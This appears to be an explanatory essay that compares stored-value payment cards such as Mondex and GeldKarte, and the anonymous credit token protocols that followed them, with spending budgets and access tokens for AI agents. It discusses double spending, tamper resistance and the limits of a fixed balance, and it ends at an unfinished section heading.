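# Stored-Value Cards as a Model for AI Access Tokens: What a Fixed Balance Can and Cannot Limit

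## What a stored-value card is, and what it means to give an AI agent a balance

A stored-value card is a payment card that carries its own balance. The buyer pays in advance, a machine writes the sum onto a magnetic stripe or a chip, and each purchase reduces the balance. In the 1990s, photocopier cards, transit farecards and European telephone cards worked this way, and banks in several countries were trying to replace coins and small notes with similar cards. Someone who loses a card with $20 on it loses that money, and a thief who finds the card can spend it.

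Companies and researchers now apply the same idea to AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks with little supervision. The agent gets a fixed allowance instead of open-ended access to computers, paid services or money, and it stops when the allowance runs out. People can therefore know how much the agent can spend without predicting what it will do. How much protection this gives depends on how closely the allowance resembles the balance on a stored-value card, a term that covers several different designs.

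### One purchase, four kinds of card

*Emerging Electronic Methods for Making Retail Payments* (Ruud and Webre, 1996), a study for the US Congressional Budget Office, describes how a customer buys a 75-cent soft drink with a debit card. The customer enters a personal identification number (PIN), and the shop's computer sends a request over a network to the customer's bank. The bank, which holds the balance, checks that the account has enough money and sends its approval back to the shop. It then debits the account and settles with the shop's bank later, usually at the end of the day. A credit card purchase works in much the same way, except that the customer draws on a line of credit and pays the bill afterwards.

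A stored-value card makes the authorization request unnecessary. The customer puts the card into the shop's terminal, which subtracts 75 cents from the balance and adds it to the terminal's own running total, completing the sale. The shop later presents that total to the card issuer and collects the money. Most such systems needed no further authorization at the till, according to *Stored Value Card Systems* (1996), a bulletin from the OCC, which regulates US national banks. Cost was a large part of the appeal. Ruud and Webre put the cheapest electronic transactions of the day at about 15 cents, a fifth of the price of the drink.

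The fourth card, the account-based prepaid card, looks the same to the customer and often goes by the same name. The holder has also paid in advance, but the record of the money is in the issuer's ledger, and the card or key only points to it. The terminal must get approval from a central database for each purchase, as it does for a debit card. *Electronic Fund Transfers* (1996), the US Federal Reserve Board's proposal for consumer rules, describes this design and gives two differences from an ordinary debit card. The holder can reach only the sum set aside for the card, and only by using the card.

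Stored value in the strict sense is value recorded on the instrument the holder carries, which the holder can spend without consulting an outside account. The Board found two versions of it. In the barer one, the card holds the only lasting record of its balance, and the issuer sees nothing except batch totals from merchants. In the other, terminals also send each transaction to a central record, typically at the end of the day, so the issuer learns what happened but too late to prevent it. (The Board never finalized the proposal, as BankersOnline's *Reg E Stored Value Cards and Periodic Statements* points out. Its value now is as a description of the machinery; it was never law.)

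*Putting the Cards before the Purse* (Effross, 1997) contrasts two kinds of prepaid telephone card. European cards stored the value on the card itself, and it fell as the call went on. Many American cards had neither chip nor stripe and carried only a PIN, which the caller entered after dialling a toll-free number. A remote database tracked the balance, so whoever ran the database could cut it off. Some buyers found that their cards stopped working before they had made the calls they had paid for.

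Nobody can easily freeze a true stored-value card once it is lost. Terminals could in principle carry lists of blocked cards, but the Federal Reserve Board thought the cost of sending out fresh lists often enough might be prohibitive. It also considered it almost certain that finders and thieves would use cards that had no PIN. The balance on the card kept the loss small. A debit card gives access to a whole bank account, so the limit on the customer's loss had to come from regulation. That limit was $50 in general and $500 if the customer was slow to report the loss of the card, but there was no limit on later losses if the customer ignored unauthorized transfers on a statement for 60 days.

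Official definitions mostly no longer make the distinction. The one US bank examiners use, reproduced in The IT Law Wiki, covers both value on the card and value in a network database. The glossary entry in NMLS's *Issuing Prepaid Access / Stored Value*, from the US licensing system for financial firms, treats "prepaid access" and "stored value" as one term. Since 2016, US consumer regulation has had the category "prepaid account", which includes reloadable plastic cards, payroll cards and mobile wallets, according to the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend's summary, *CFPB Issues Long-Awaited Prepaid Account Products Final Rule* (2016). Central banks instead narrowed the term. The CPSS's *Glossary* (2003) defines a stored value card as a prepaid card that the holder can reload.

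FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes unit, replaced the term "stored value" with "prepaid access" in its *Bank Secrecy Act Regulations; Definitions and Other Regulations Relating to Prepaid Access* (2011), on the ground that no value is actually stored on the card. The money does stay with the issuer in every design, and the card holds at most a record of what the issuer owes. But where that record is kept determines who can check the balance, who can alter it, and whether a sale can go through when the network is down.

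### AI agents and two meanings of "token"

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions to pursue a goal that a person has set. The model writes a command, such as to search the web, run code or make a payment. Ordinary software carries out the command and returns the result as text, and the model then writes the next command. This loop may repeat three times or several thousand. Each round costs money because it uses compute, the work of the specialised processors that run the model.

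Providers usually meter that use in model tokens. A model token is a unit of text that a language model reads or writes, often a short word or a fragment of a longer one. Providers charge per million model tokens, commonly more for text the model writes than for text it reads. An agent that rereads a long document on every round can therefore run up a large bill while writing very little. Model tokens measure compute only roughly, since a large model uses more compute per token than a small one.

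An access token is a digital credential, in practice a string of characters, that lets its holder use a service. The agent's software attaches the string to each request, and the service checks it before acting on the request. The access token does not represent text or a quantity, and requests do not use it up. An agent can use ten million model tokens with a single access token, which stays the same throughout.

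Many access tokens are strings that the service looks up in its own records to find out who the customer is and what that customer may do, much as the American phone company did with the PIN. A capability token is an access token that contains a list of what its holder may do, for example read the files in one folder but not delete them. It may also include a budget and an expiry date, and a cryptographic signature can let the service detect whether anyone has altered the terms.

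Older writing on payment cards uses "token" in another sense. Ruud and Webre use it for the electronic units of value that pass from the card to the shop's till, which are closer to coins than to either kind of token described above.

### The card and the agent, part by part

The comparison pairs the parts of a card system with the parts of an agent's access as follows.

| Card system | AI agent | What the part does |
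|---|---|---|
| Card | Access token | Gives its holder the means to spend |
| Balance | Budget in model tokens, processor time, money or number of actions | Sets the total |
| Merchant's terminal | Service that receives the agent's request | Compares the price with the balance, then deducts or refuses |
| Top-up | Renewal of the budget | Restores room to spend |
| Single-shop card | Access token with a restricted scope | Narrows what the balance can buy |

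If an access token only points to an account, the agent carries no balance and the arrangement is account-based prepaid, like the spending caps that AI providers offer. A capability token with a budget written into it is closer to stored value, but something outside the agent still has to subtract what it spends, as a terminal does with a card. A budget stated only in the agent's instructions has nothing to do this, so it relies on the agent to keep count.

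Terminals also have a simpler task than AI services, because the price of a soft drink is set before the sale. The cost of a request to a language model depends partly on how much the model writes, so a service can only refuse unaffordable requests before their cost is known.

Top-ups need care because they raise the total that can be spent. The OCC distinguished disposable cards, which hold a one-time fixed amount, from reloadable ones. An agent whose $20 budget renews every morning can spend $7,300 in a year, so calling this a $20 limit makes little sense unless somebody looks at the results before each renewal.

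A single-shop card limits where the holder can spend money as well as how much. FinCEN uses the term "closed loop" for value that the holder can use only with a defined merchant or set of locations, such as a retail chain, a college campus or a subway system. A general-purpose card works at many unrelated businesses. For an agent, the equivalent restriction is scope, the set of actions an access token permits regardless of the remaining balance. Scope and balance are separate controls, so either can be tight while the other is loose. For example, an agent with $500 left and permission only to read weather data can spend the money only on weather data.

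A few card systems, such as the British Mondex, also let one holder transfer value directly to another holder's card. The equivalent among agents is delegation, in which one agent passes part of its authority or budget to another.

### What the card guarantees

Write *L* for the amount loaded onto a card and *b* for the balance, so that *b* = *L* at the start. The terminal follows one rule. It accepts a purchase at price *p* only if *p* ≤ *b*, and when it accepts, it replaces *b* with *b* − *p*. The balance can then never fall below zero, and after *n* purchases

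*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ = *L* − *b* ≤ *L*.

For a reloadable card, *L* is the sum of all the loads. Total spending cannot exceed the amount loaded, regardless of who holds the card, what they buy or why. The issuer therefore knows its exposure in advance, where exposure means the most that the party granting a balance can lose through its use. The issuer of a $20 card will never owe merchants more than $20 on it, and it has already collected that $20.

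A card's balance stops at zero only if the issuer enforces that limit, and some prepaid accounts can go negative. *Rules Concerning Prepaid Accounts Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* (2018), from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), widened the circumstances in which issuers may allow this, starting in April 2019.

Even with the rule, the guarantee holds only if nobody can forge or copy the balance, every use deducts from it, the units are interchangeable, and no use can cause a loss greater than the amount it deducts.

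The balance on a card is only data, so the obvious threat is copying. If someone makes fifty working copies of a $20 card, terminals will accept $1,000 of purchases, even though each terminal applies its rule correctly. This is called double spending, which means using the same value twice, either by copying it or by presenting it in two places before either has a record of the other transaction. Ruud and Webre report that card makers typically encrypted the ledger on the chip to prevent this. They add that counterfeits could cost the issuer heavily and would be harder to detect without an outside check at the till. A central ledger handles copies more simply, because two people with the same PIN draw on the same balance, provided the ledger processes requests one at a time. Access tokens are strings of text, so anyone who can read one can copy it.

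The requirement that every use incur a charge is easier to overlook. The sum above includes only purchases that a terminal has charged for. If a photocopier's card reader breaks and the machine makes free copies, the inequality still holds, because those copies are not in the sum. An agent's balance likewise limits only what the meter counts. A budget in model tokens counts the length of an email the agent writes, but it may count nothing more if the agent's software then sends that email to ten thousand people.

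A stored-value card needs only one number because money is fungible, meaning any unit can replace any other. An agent may use model tokens, processor time and paid services at once, and adding these up requires an exchange rate. Prices provide one for billing, but it is less clear whether they provide one for limiting an agent, since a dollar may buy a lot of text from a weak model or a little from a strong one.

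The remaining condition links spending to loss. Suppose that use *i* has price *pᵢ* and can cause the granting party a loss of at most *ℓᵢ*. If *ℓᵢ* ≤ *pᵢ* for every use, total losses stay within total spending, and so within *L*. Card issuers could take this for granted because the issuer owes the shop 75 cents for the drink and nothing more. Even if the customer buys matches and burns down someone's shed, the issuer doesn't bear that loss. An agent, however, commonly works on the granting party's own property, with access to that party's files, customers and bank accounts. For the card's guarantee to hold fully for an agent, the price of each action would have to be at least as large as the damage the action could do.

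## Electronic purses: Mondex, GeldKarte and the central banks' security report

Electronic purses were chip cards that held money for small purchases at many different businesses. In the 1990s, banks had to stop people from forging or copying the balances on these cards, even though any customer could take one home and try to break it. Britain's Mondex and Germany's GeldKarte both let customers pay without contacting a bank. GeldKarte's operators kept a record for each card, while Mondex's inventors deliberately left such records out of their design. This difference affected how soon a bank would notice forged money.

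### A Mondex payment between two cards

NatWest, a large British bank, started Mondex in 1990. Staff at one of the bank's London computer centres used the cards from 1992, and a public trial opened in Swindon in July 1995. Clarke (1996) reported in *The Mondex Value-Card Scheme* that the trial had 8,000 cards and 700 merchants after three months. Clarke, a consultant who visited Swindon and talked to Mondex staff, found little public information about the scheme's security and guessed at some of the missing details.

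*Value transfer system*, a patent by Jones and Higgins that goes back to a 1991 application and later belonged to Mondex International, describes a payment between two cards that can both sign messages. Each card signs with its own secret key, and any other card can check the signature with the matching public key. The scheme's operator has a master pair of keys and, before issuing a card, signs the card's public key with the master secret key. The signed copy serves as a certificate that the card is genuine. Every card also carries the master public key, so it can check another card's certificate without contacting a bank.

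Suppose a customer pays a shop £5.

1. The shop's card creates a transaction identifier, which combines the card's own identity with a running number. It signs the identifier and sends it to the customer's card along with its certificate.
2. The customer's card checks the certificate and the signature.
3. The customer's card subtracts £5 from its balance.
4. It then puts the amount and the identifier into a message, signs the message and sends it with its own certificate.
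5. The shop's card checks this certificate and signature.
6. It also checks that the identifier is the one it has just issued, and aborts if not.
7. It adds £5 to its balance.
8. It sends back a signed acknowledgement.

By the end of step 5, each card has checked that the other holds a certified key (mutual authentication). The identifier prevents the £5 message from being used twice. If the customer records the message and sends it again, the shop's card rejects it because it now requires a new running number. Another shop's card also rejects it, because the identifier contains the identity of the first shop's card.

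The order of the debit and the credit determines what happens if somebody pulls out a card halfway through. Say a customer pays £5 from a card holding £20 to a shop's card holding £100. After step 3 the balances are £15 and £100, and the £5 is on neither card until step 7. If the payment breaks off between those steps, the card holder loses £5 unless somebody restores it. Debiting first protects the issuer, because if the shop's card added the money first, a break would leave the £5 on both cards, and customers could make money by removing their cards at the right moment.

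The holder then needs a way to claim the money back. Jones and Higgins have both cards log failed transactions for use in disputes. Mondex cards kept such an "exception log", and the cardholder conditions let the bank rely on it as conclusive evidence. Failures seem to have been rare. Mondex told Clarke that the first million transactions in the London trial had produced about 30 entries. But if the connection fails between steps 7 and 8, the shop has its £5 and the customer's card has no acknowledgement, so nobody can tell from the customer's log alone whether a refund is due.

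### Why the chip carries the whole guarantee

The shop's card can check the certificate, the signature and the identifier, but not step 3, because it has no access to the balance on the customer's card. In a debit card purchase, the bank makes the deduction itself. An offline payment relies instead on the assumptions that a valid signature comes from a genuine chip and that a genuine chip always deducts the money before it signs.

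An attacker can defeat those assumptions in several ways. Someone who extracts the secret key and certificate from a chip can sign £5 payments on a laptop, with no balance at all. Someone who can write to the chip's memory can change £5 to £500. An attacker could also save the memory's contents while the card is full and restore them whenever it is empty. In each case, every payment has a fresh identifier and a valid signature, so the shop's card accepts it. This is double spending, and the cryptography does not prevent it because the attacker uses a genuine key.

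Only the chip's tamper resistance, its ability to keep people from reading or changing its contents, prevents this. That is a demanding requirement for a cheap chip, since the person with the most to gain from breaking it may carry it for years.

Clarke reports that the two chips in a Swindon transaction used the same secret key, and that Mondex planned to move to separate public and secret keys for the national launch. On this point the Swindon cards were weaker than the patent's design, because the key a card used to check payments could also be used to forge them.

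The bank would also have found it hard to notice forged money. Under Jones and Higgins's design, a shop redeems its accumulated total without listing the payments behind it, and the bank keeps a running figure for the value it has issued minus the value it has redeemed. If this figure is £10 million and shops redeem £1 million of forged money, it falls to £9 million, just as it would if the money were real. From this figure alone, the bank can be sure of forgery only once it has redeemed more than it issued.

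Jones and Higgins gave their reason for this when discussing an earlier Casio patent, in which the bank keeps a matching account for every card and shops report every purchase. They objected that reconciling all those small payments would overwhelm even the most modern equipment, and that the records would reveal people's spending habits. They also considered a proposal by the cryptographer David Chaum, in which each electronic coin carries encrypted information about the buyer that helps the bank detect coins spent twice. The bank would still have to record every coin, and nobody could split a coin to pay a smaller sum. Chaum's method also catches double spending only after the shop has handed over the goods.

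Clarke suggested that if forged value were truly undetectable, perhaps no participant would lose, since the forger would in effect have minted currency. This seems right only while the forged value keeps circulating. Once shops redeem it, the banks pay out money that no customer paid in.

### GeldKarte and its shadow accounts

The German banks launched GeldKarte in 1996 with something close to the Casio arrangement. A customer could load up to DM 400, then about $240, according to the *Survey of electronic money developments* (2001) from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own and use to coordinate their work. Loading from a bank account required a PIN and a connection to the bank, but paying required neither. The terminal moved the money from the customer's card to the retailer's card, and the retailer generally sent its takings to a recording centre once a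 day for settlement.

Those centres kept what critics called shadow accounts, which recorded the amount and time of every purchase made with each card and a code that identified the merchant. Anyone who combined these records with the customer's personal details could trace years of shopping, and the banks had not told customers that the accounts existed. In March 1998 Germany's federal and state data protection commissioners (the Konferenz der Datenschutzbeauftragten des Bundes und der Länder) objected to the accounts in *Datenschutzprobleme der Geldkarte*. They wanted the data deleted or at least anonymised after settlement, and they wanted banks to offer "white cards" with no link to a person.

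The same records can be used to check each card for forgery. Let *L* be the total a customer has loaded onto a card and *S* the total that shops report was spent from it. A genuine card always has *S* ≤ *L*. If *S* is larger, either somebody has forged value or the records contain an error, and the centre can tell which card to investigate. The commissioners were writing about privacy, so it is unclear from their resolution whether the banks kept the accounts for this purpose.

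A centre that ran the check would still learn of a forgery only after the sale, and somebody would then have to stop the card. Even a customer who reported a card lost could not fully stop it. Under the German bank Berenberg's 2021 card terms, customers could block further loading, but whoever had the card might still spend what was already on it. GeldKarte kept the balance both on the chip and in a central record. The chip determined whether a purchase went through, and the central record could show afterwards whether it should have.

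### What the central banks' study found

In November 1995 the central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a group of large industrial economies, commissioned several studies of electronic money. A task force led by Israel Sendrovic of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York studied security. It met regularly between January and March 1996 and talked to companies developing the products. The BIS published its report, *Security of electronic money*, in August 1996. The task force did not evaluate any particular product, and the schemes it studied were still pilots or under development. It found that the suppliers' own security assessments had covered only parts of their systems.

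Excerpts in American Banker's *Central Banks' Task Force Sees No Need for Alarm* list the attacks the task force considered. An attacker might steal or duplicate a genuine device, or build a fake one that other devices accept. An attacker might also change the data on a device or in a message, or alter the software so that the device stops following its designers' rules. The task force expected most attackers to want money, although some might only want to disrupt the system. It also considered accidental losses from faulty equipment.

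The central banks' report called tamper resistance and cryptography the critical safeguards for cards. Its annex on chips, *Smart card security*, describes how tamper resistance worked in practice. Manufacturers scattered the components across the chip and spread the wiring over two layers, sometimes adding dummy wires to mislead anyone who opened it. The chip would not run at the very low speeds that made its electrical signals easy to measure. After testing a chip, the manufacturer physically disabled the test pins so that they could not be used to access the inside. Some data records had a check value, and the chip could block access to a record that no longer matched its value. A card with limited memory and a shared-key encryption processor cost about $5 in large quantities.

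The task force knew of no published break of a smart card, though people had tampered with simpler memory cards. It warned that new attacks could make the existing defences obsolete, and that criminals might find it easier to steal finished cards before the banks issued them. *Security of E-Money* (1996), a November post on a mailing list for cryptography enthusiasts, told readers to compare the report's architecture with the "recent demolition" by Anderson and Kuhn and by Biham and Shamir, two pairs of researchers who had just published attacks on supposedly tamper-resistant devices.

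Other measures in the report matter most after a chip has failed. Operators can look for odd spending patterns and keep cumulative totals for each device, as GeldKarte's shadow accounts did. They can require devices to contact the central system from time to time, and they can send terminals a list of blocked cards. Expiry dates limit how long a compromised card or balance remains usable.

Limits on successive transfers address a problem specific to schemes like Mondex. If money can pass through ten purses before it reaches a bank, the operator has little chance of finding out which purse created it. The task force thought this lack of information might be a bigger problem than the transfers themselves, and that other security measures could partly make up for it.

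When the BIS surveyed the field in 2001, Mondex was still the only scheme that let holders pay each other directly, but the French version allowed such transfers only between members of the same family. Its operator also planned to add fraud detection based on the activity of individual purses, a step back towards the records Jones and Higgins had tried to avoid.

In a later patent, also called *Value transfer system*, each purse belongs to a class, such as consumer, shop or bank, and stores a list of the classes it can pay. An issuer could, for example, let consumer purses pay shops but not other consumers, which would leave a thief fewer ways to turn a stolen balance into cash. The list is an early form of scope. Because the paying purse checks the list, the rule restrains a thief with an intact card but not a forger who controls the chip.

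The task force thought a low maximum balance might be "one of the simplest yet most effective deterrents to fraud". With a low limit, a thief gains little from one card, and a forger has to work in small amounts. Shops' devices could hold far more, which made them more likely targets, and the task force suggested extra protection for the more valuable ones.

The central banks' 1996 report concluded that none of the measures it listed, including a low limit, was enough by itself. It also concluded that designers could make chip-based systems about as secure as other common ways of paying in shops if they combined the measures and applied them rigorously. Some central banks acted on the advice. By 2001 the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, had drawn up a security questionnaire based partly on the report, and the Bank of France had made sure that independent laboratories would evaluate the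 French purses.

### One stolen card and one broken chip

A thief who stole one GeldKarte could spend at most DM 400, the card's maximum balance, and usually far less. The Bundesbank's *Recent developments in electronic money* (1999) counted 50 million cards with the purse function in 1998 and DM 113 million stored on prepaid cards that December, or DM 2.26 per card. Even customers who used the purse loaded an average of only DM 104 at a time.

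The limit on losses from theft also depends on keeping the thief from reloading the card. Clarke pointed out that a thief who had seen a Mondex holder enter the secret code could draw more money from the linked bank account. The holder could then lose more than the card's balance, which Mondex expected to limit to about £500.

A flaw in the chip design is a different matter, because it lets forgers refill their cards without paying. Suppose they have *N* cards, refill each one *r* times a day, and can spend at most *B* after each refill. If terminals go on accepting the cards for *T* days, the loss can reach

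*N* × *r* × *B* × *T*.

The next table uses GeldKarte's limit of DM 400 for *B* except in the last row. The other numbers are invented for illustration.

| Case | Calculation | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| One stolen card | 1 × DM 400 | DM 400 |
| 100 stolen cards | 100 × DM 400 | DM 40,000 |
| 100 forged cards, 5 refills a day, 30 days | 100 × 5 × DM 400 × 30 | DM 6,000,000 |
| The same cards, stopped after 2 days | 100 × 5 × DM 400 × 2 | DM 400,000 |
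| The same cards for 30 days, with a limit of DM 100 | 100 × 5 × DM 100 × 30 | DM 1,500,000 |

The forged cards cause 150 times the loss of the stolen ones, although no card holds more than DM 400. Cutting the maximum balance to a quarter cuts the loss to a quarter, unless the forgers refill more often. Stopping the cards sooner has a larger effect here, but it requires both a record that reveals the forgery and a way to send that information to terminals. Without these, the formula puts no limit on *N* or *T*.

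Small purchases also slow forgers down. By the end of 1998 the average GeldKarte purchase was just under DM 10, so spending DM 2,000 a day with one forged card would take about 200 purchases. A dishonest shopkeeper could avoid making these purchases by accepting forged value without selling anything and then redeeming it, which is another reason to protect and monitor shops' devices more closely.

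### How the purses ended, and what offline digital cash keeps

Customers rarely used the purses. GeldKarte holders made 12.1 million purchases in 1998, about one for every four cards. The Bundesbank cited fees that merchants thought too high, a shortage of terminals, and customers who saw little reason to change their habits. Mondex was also little used in France, where the BIS reported that the Mondex operator had created 109,000 purses by April 2001, of which about 1,500 were active in any month, with one transaction each.

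Mondex fell out of use, and the German banks closed GeldKarte on 31 December 2024, giving customers until March 2025 to reclaim their remaining balances. By then most people preferred contactless payment, and fewer than 1% of cards with the GeldKarte function were used in 2018. The maximum balance had barely changed. According to Electronic Payments International, it was €200 after Germany adopted the euro, which is almost exactly DM 400. GeldKarte lasted 28 years, but this is weak evidence about the strength of its chips, because the scheme held so little money that skilled attackers had little reason to try.

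Central banks designing digital cash have returned to the same idea, because people want to pay when the network is down. In the planned digital euro, two people could pay each other offline by holding their devices together, with the money stored on the devices. The European Commission's 2023 draft law provides for limits on how much a device can hold and pay offline, as a safeguard against money laundering. Such limits would also cap the loss from a stolen phone and make forgers work in small amounts, as GeldKarte's limits did, but they would not stop someone who had broken the chip from refilling it.

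The digital euro would also limit each person's total holdings, mainly to keep people from moving large sums out of their bank accounts. Unlike a limit per device, which only requires the device to enforce it, a limit per person requires a way to tell people apart.

### Software agents have no sealed chip

The BIS task force saw tamper-resistant chips as a significant advantage of cards over money stored in software on ordinary computers. AI agents usually lack this protection, because their software runs on ordinary computers and their access tokens are strings of text. Operators routinely back agents up, restore them and run several copies at once.

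Suppose an agent keeps its own $20 balance in a file. It spends $15 and crashes, and its operator restores last night's backup, which resets the balance to $20. The agent can now spend $35 in total without anyone attacking the system, whereas a Mondex forger would have had to break into a chip to do the same.

Signing the balance does not stop an agent from spending it more than once. An agent with a signed $20 capability token can present it to ten services that do not share their records. Each service accepts the token as an unspent $20, so the agent can spend $200. Cutting the budget to $2 reduces the possible loss to $20, which is still ten times what the issuer intended.

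Agents therefore need a record outside the holder's control, which is the part of GeldKarte that its privacy critics disliked. GeldKarte's recording centres received details of a purchase only afterwards. An agent that calls an online service already has a network connection, so the service can check the record before it acts. Cryptographic credits can let the agent hold its own balance without special hardware, but a server still has to check that each credit hasn't already been spent.

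## Anonymous credit tokens: a balance the client really holds

Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT) is a proposed protocol in which a customer buys credits from an online service and keeps the balance on their own computer. The service can check that the customer has enough credit for a request without learning who the customer is or how much credit remains. No sealed chip protects the balance, so an agent can copy it any number of times, but the service accepts only the first copy it receives.

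### Chaum's four cards and the blind signature

*Prepaid Smart Card Techniques*, a comparison on David Chaum's website, sorts prepaid chip cards into four types:

- A memory card only stores data behind a password. A fraudster who puts a small computer between the card and the till can record the exchange and then imitate a full card indefinitely.
- A shared-key card encrypts a random number from the till together with the amount, using a secret key that the till also needs. Breaking into one till can therefore endanger every card. The Mondex cards in Swindon seem to have been of this type.
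- A signature-creating card signs each payment itself, as in Jones and Higgins's patent, and needs a more expensive chip.
- A signature-transporting card stores signatures that the provider made in advance and fills them in like blank cheques. Tills need only a public key to check them.

Signature-transporting cards are the only type that isn't identified at every payment, because they can use a different signature each time. The provider could still recognise its own signatures when shops sent them in. Chaum's remedy was the blind signature, which lets somebody sign a message without seeing it.

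One version uses the RSA signature scheme. The signer publishes a number *N* and an exponent *e*, and keeps another exponent *d* secret. The signature on a number *m* is *m*ᵈ, where all arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by *N*. The customer chooses a random serial number *m* and a random blinding factor *r*, and sends *m* × *r*ᵉ. The signer raises this to the power *d*, which gives *m*ᵈ × *r*, and the customer divides by *r* to get *m*ᵈ.

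This example uses *N* = 33, *e* = 3 and *d* = 7, which are far too small to be secure. To hide serial number 4, a customer with blinding factor 7 sends 19, and the signer returns 13. The customer divides by 7 modulo 33 and gets 16, because 7 × 16 = 112, which leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 33. Anyone can check that 16 is a valid signature on 4, since 16³ leaves a remainder of 4. The signer has seen only 19 and 13, so it can't connect the pair (4, 16) with this customer when somebody spends it.

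A signer who can't see the message can't check a balance written in it, so each signature is worth a fixed amount, like a coin. Privacy Pass, a 2018 protocol that lets users of the anonymous Tor network skip some of the puzzles websites use to block bots, uses single-use signatures of this kind. *Anonymous credentials* (2025), from the web security company Cloudflare, gives two reasons these signatures suit AI agents poorly. A thousand requests need a thousand signatures, which add about 500 kilobytes of traffic, and a site that catches an agent attacking it can't cancel the agent's remaining signatures.

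### Spending 30 credits out of 100

In *Anonymous Credit Tokens*, Schlesinger and Katz (2026) replace the coins with a single credential that holds a balance and gives change. They work at Google and submitted the design to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body. Suppose an agent's operator buys 100 credits from a language model service, and the agent then makes a request that costs 30.

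1. The agent's software, called the client, chooses a random serial number *k*₁ and a random blinding factor. It seals both in a commitment, a value that hides the numbers but prevents the client from changing them later, and sends this to the service.
2. The service adds the balance of 100 and a context, such as the site's name and the current month, and signs the whole. It sees the balance and the context but not the serial number. It also proves that it signed with its published key, so it can't mark one customer with a special key.
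3. To spend, the client reveals *k*₁, the context and the price of 30. It keeps the original signature to itself, because the service would recognise it. Instead it sends a scrambled version with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything more. The statement here is that the client has a valid signature on *k*₁, this context and some balance.
4. The client also proves that the hidden balance covers the 30 credits, and sends a commitment to the remainder and a new serial number, *k*₂.
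5. The service looks for *k*₁ in its list of used serial numbers. If *k*₁ is not there and the proofs are correct, the service adds it to the list.
6. The service signs the new commitment without seeing what is in it. The client now has a credential for 70 credits. Schlesinger and Katz call this reply a refund, even when none of the 30 credits come back.
7. The client tries to spend the old credential again. It has to reveal *k*₁, because the signature covers that number, and the service finds *k*₁ on its list and refuses.

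The proof in step 4 has to deal with an oddity of the arithmetic, which wraps around at a prime number *q* of about 2²⁵². If the client tried to spend 130 credits, the remainder would be *q* − 30, an enormous positive number, instead of −30. The client therefore writes the remainder in binary and proves that each digit is 0 or 1. With eight digits, the largest possible balance is 255, and the equation for the purchase is

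100 − 30 = 70 = 64 + 4 + 2, or 01000110 in binary.

The number *q* − 30 can't be written in eight binary digits, so a client that overspends can't complete the proof. The client commits to each digit separately, and the service takes a weighted sum of these commitments to get the one it signs in step 6. A client therefore can't prove a remainder of 70 and then get a signature on 200.

The service must also check the amount. A client with 100 credits that "spent" −50 would have a remainder of 150, which fits into eight digits. In *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Credit Tokens*, a companion draft on using ACT over the web, Schlesinger and Meunier (2026) advise sites to compare the amount with the price they asked for.

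The price of a language model request is rarely known in advance, so ACT lets the service return part of what the client spent. In Schlesinger and Katz's test data for programmers, a client spends 30 of its 100 credits, gets 10 back and has 80 left. This is a reservation, which means setting aside the most an operation could cost before it starts and settling the true cost afterwards.

### The list of used serial numbers

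The service keeps no account holding the customer's balance. If the client loses its credential, the credits are gone, and a thief who copies the credential can spend them by reaching the service before the client does. The credential resembles a stored-value card in both respects. But Mondex relied on a tamper-resistant chip to stop people from reusing old balances, while ACT relies on the list in step 5.

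If an operator restores last night's backup of an agent, the backup contains a credential that the agent has already used, and the service refuses it because it is on the list. The operator can still lose money, because the client needs the secret numbers behind the new credential to use the service's reply, and the backup may not contain them. Schlesinger and Katz therefore require clients to save these numbers before sending a request, and services to keep their replies available, at least for a stated period, for clients that missed them. An interrupted £5 payment between Mondex cards put only the £5 at risk, whereas an interrupted ACT request can cost the client its whole remaining balance.

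All servers that accept the same credentials must share one list of spent credentials. Suppose a service runs two data centres with the same signing key but separate lists. A client with 100 credits spends one credit at each, using the same credential, and receives two new credentials for 99 credits each. It then does the same with each new credential. After ten rounds it has 1,024 credentials for 90 credits each, or 92,160 credits. A signed balance that gives no change could be spent only once per list, but here the client can also spend the change at both data centres, so the original 100 credits no longer limit its spending.

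The list must also survive crashes, because a service that loses it will accept old credentials again. The service must check and record each serial number in one indivisible step. Otherwise, two copies of a credential that arrive together could both pass the check before the service records either.

The service stores only 32 bytes per request, or about 12 gigabytes a year at a million requests a day. It can delete old entries if the context makes credentials expire. Sites with different contexts can keep separate lists, because a credential for one doesn't work at the other.

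Checking an ACT credential also requires the secret signing key, so only the organisation that issues the credits can accept them. This makes ACT a closed-loop system, like a card for one shop. In February 2026 Schlesinger and Katz were working on a variant that lets others check the proof of payment, but whoever accepts the credits would still need the list.

Crapis and Buterin, in *ZK API Usage Credits*, punish double spending as well as blocking it. Their customers put down a deposit and get numbered tickets, each good for one request. Every request reveals one point on a straight line,

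*y* = *k* + *a* × *x*,

where *k* is the customer's secret key, *a* depends on the key and the ticket number, and *x* depends on the content of the request. One point reveals nothing useful about *k*, but two points determine the line. If *k* = 7 and *a* = 3, one request might reveal the point (2, 13). A different request with the same ticket might reveal (5, 22). The slope is then 9 ÷ 3 = 3, so the key is 13 − 6 = 7, and anyone who works it out can claim the deposit. The server still needs a database of spent tickets to notice the second request.

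Nobody seems to have found a way for software alone to prevent double spending offline. Chaum writes in *Offline eCash 2.0* that software-only schemes, including his own earlier ones, don't give strong assurance that a payment is final. He also considers trusted chips such as Mondex's vulnerable. He proposes a plastic card full of glitter, which is hard to clone, with payment codes under scratch-off tiles. The seller can see which codes have already been uncovered, which isn't possible with an AI agent's files.

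### The gain in privacy

With an ordinary access token, the client sends the same string with every request, so the provider can link all of a customer's requests. With ACT, the provider can't match a request to a purchase or tell from the credentials whether two requests came from the same client. This property, called unlinkability, holds even against an attacker with unlimited computing power. A sufficiently large quantum computer could forge credits, but it couldn't use the credentials to identify past customers.

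The service still sees the time, the amount spent, the context and usually the network address. A service that gave each customer a different context could link all of that customer's requests, so Schlesinger and Katz tell services that need full unlinkability to use shared contexts.

Requests to a language model also reveal a lot by themselves. A former Hugging Face engineer, commenting on Crapis and Buterin's proposal, argued that a provider could group anonymous requests by features such as response time and output length. Another commenter expected the prompts to identify long-term users anyway. Agents' requests are even easier to link because agents often resend the conversation so far in each round, so the provider can see that round 12 continues round 11 without looking at any credential. ACT would probably be better at keeping an agent's tasks unlinked from each other and from the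 buyer's name than at keeping the steps of one task unlinked.

### The cost to misuse detection

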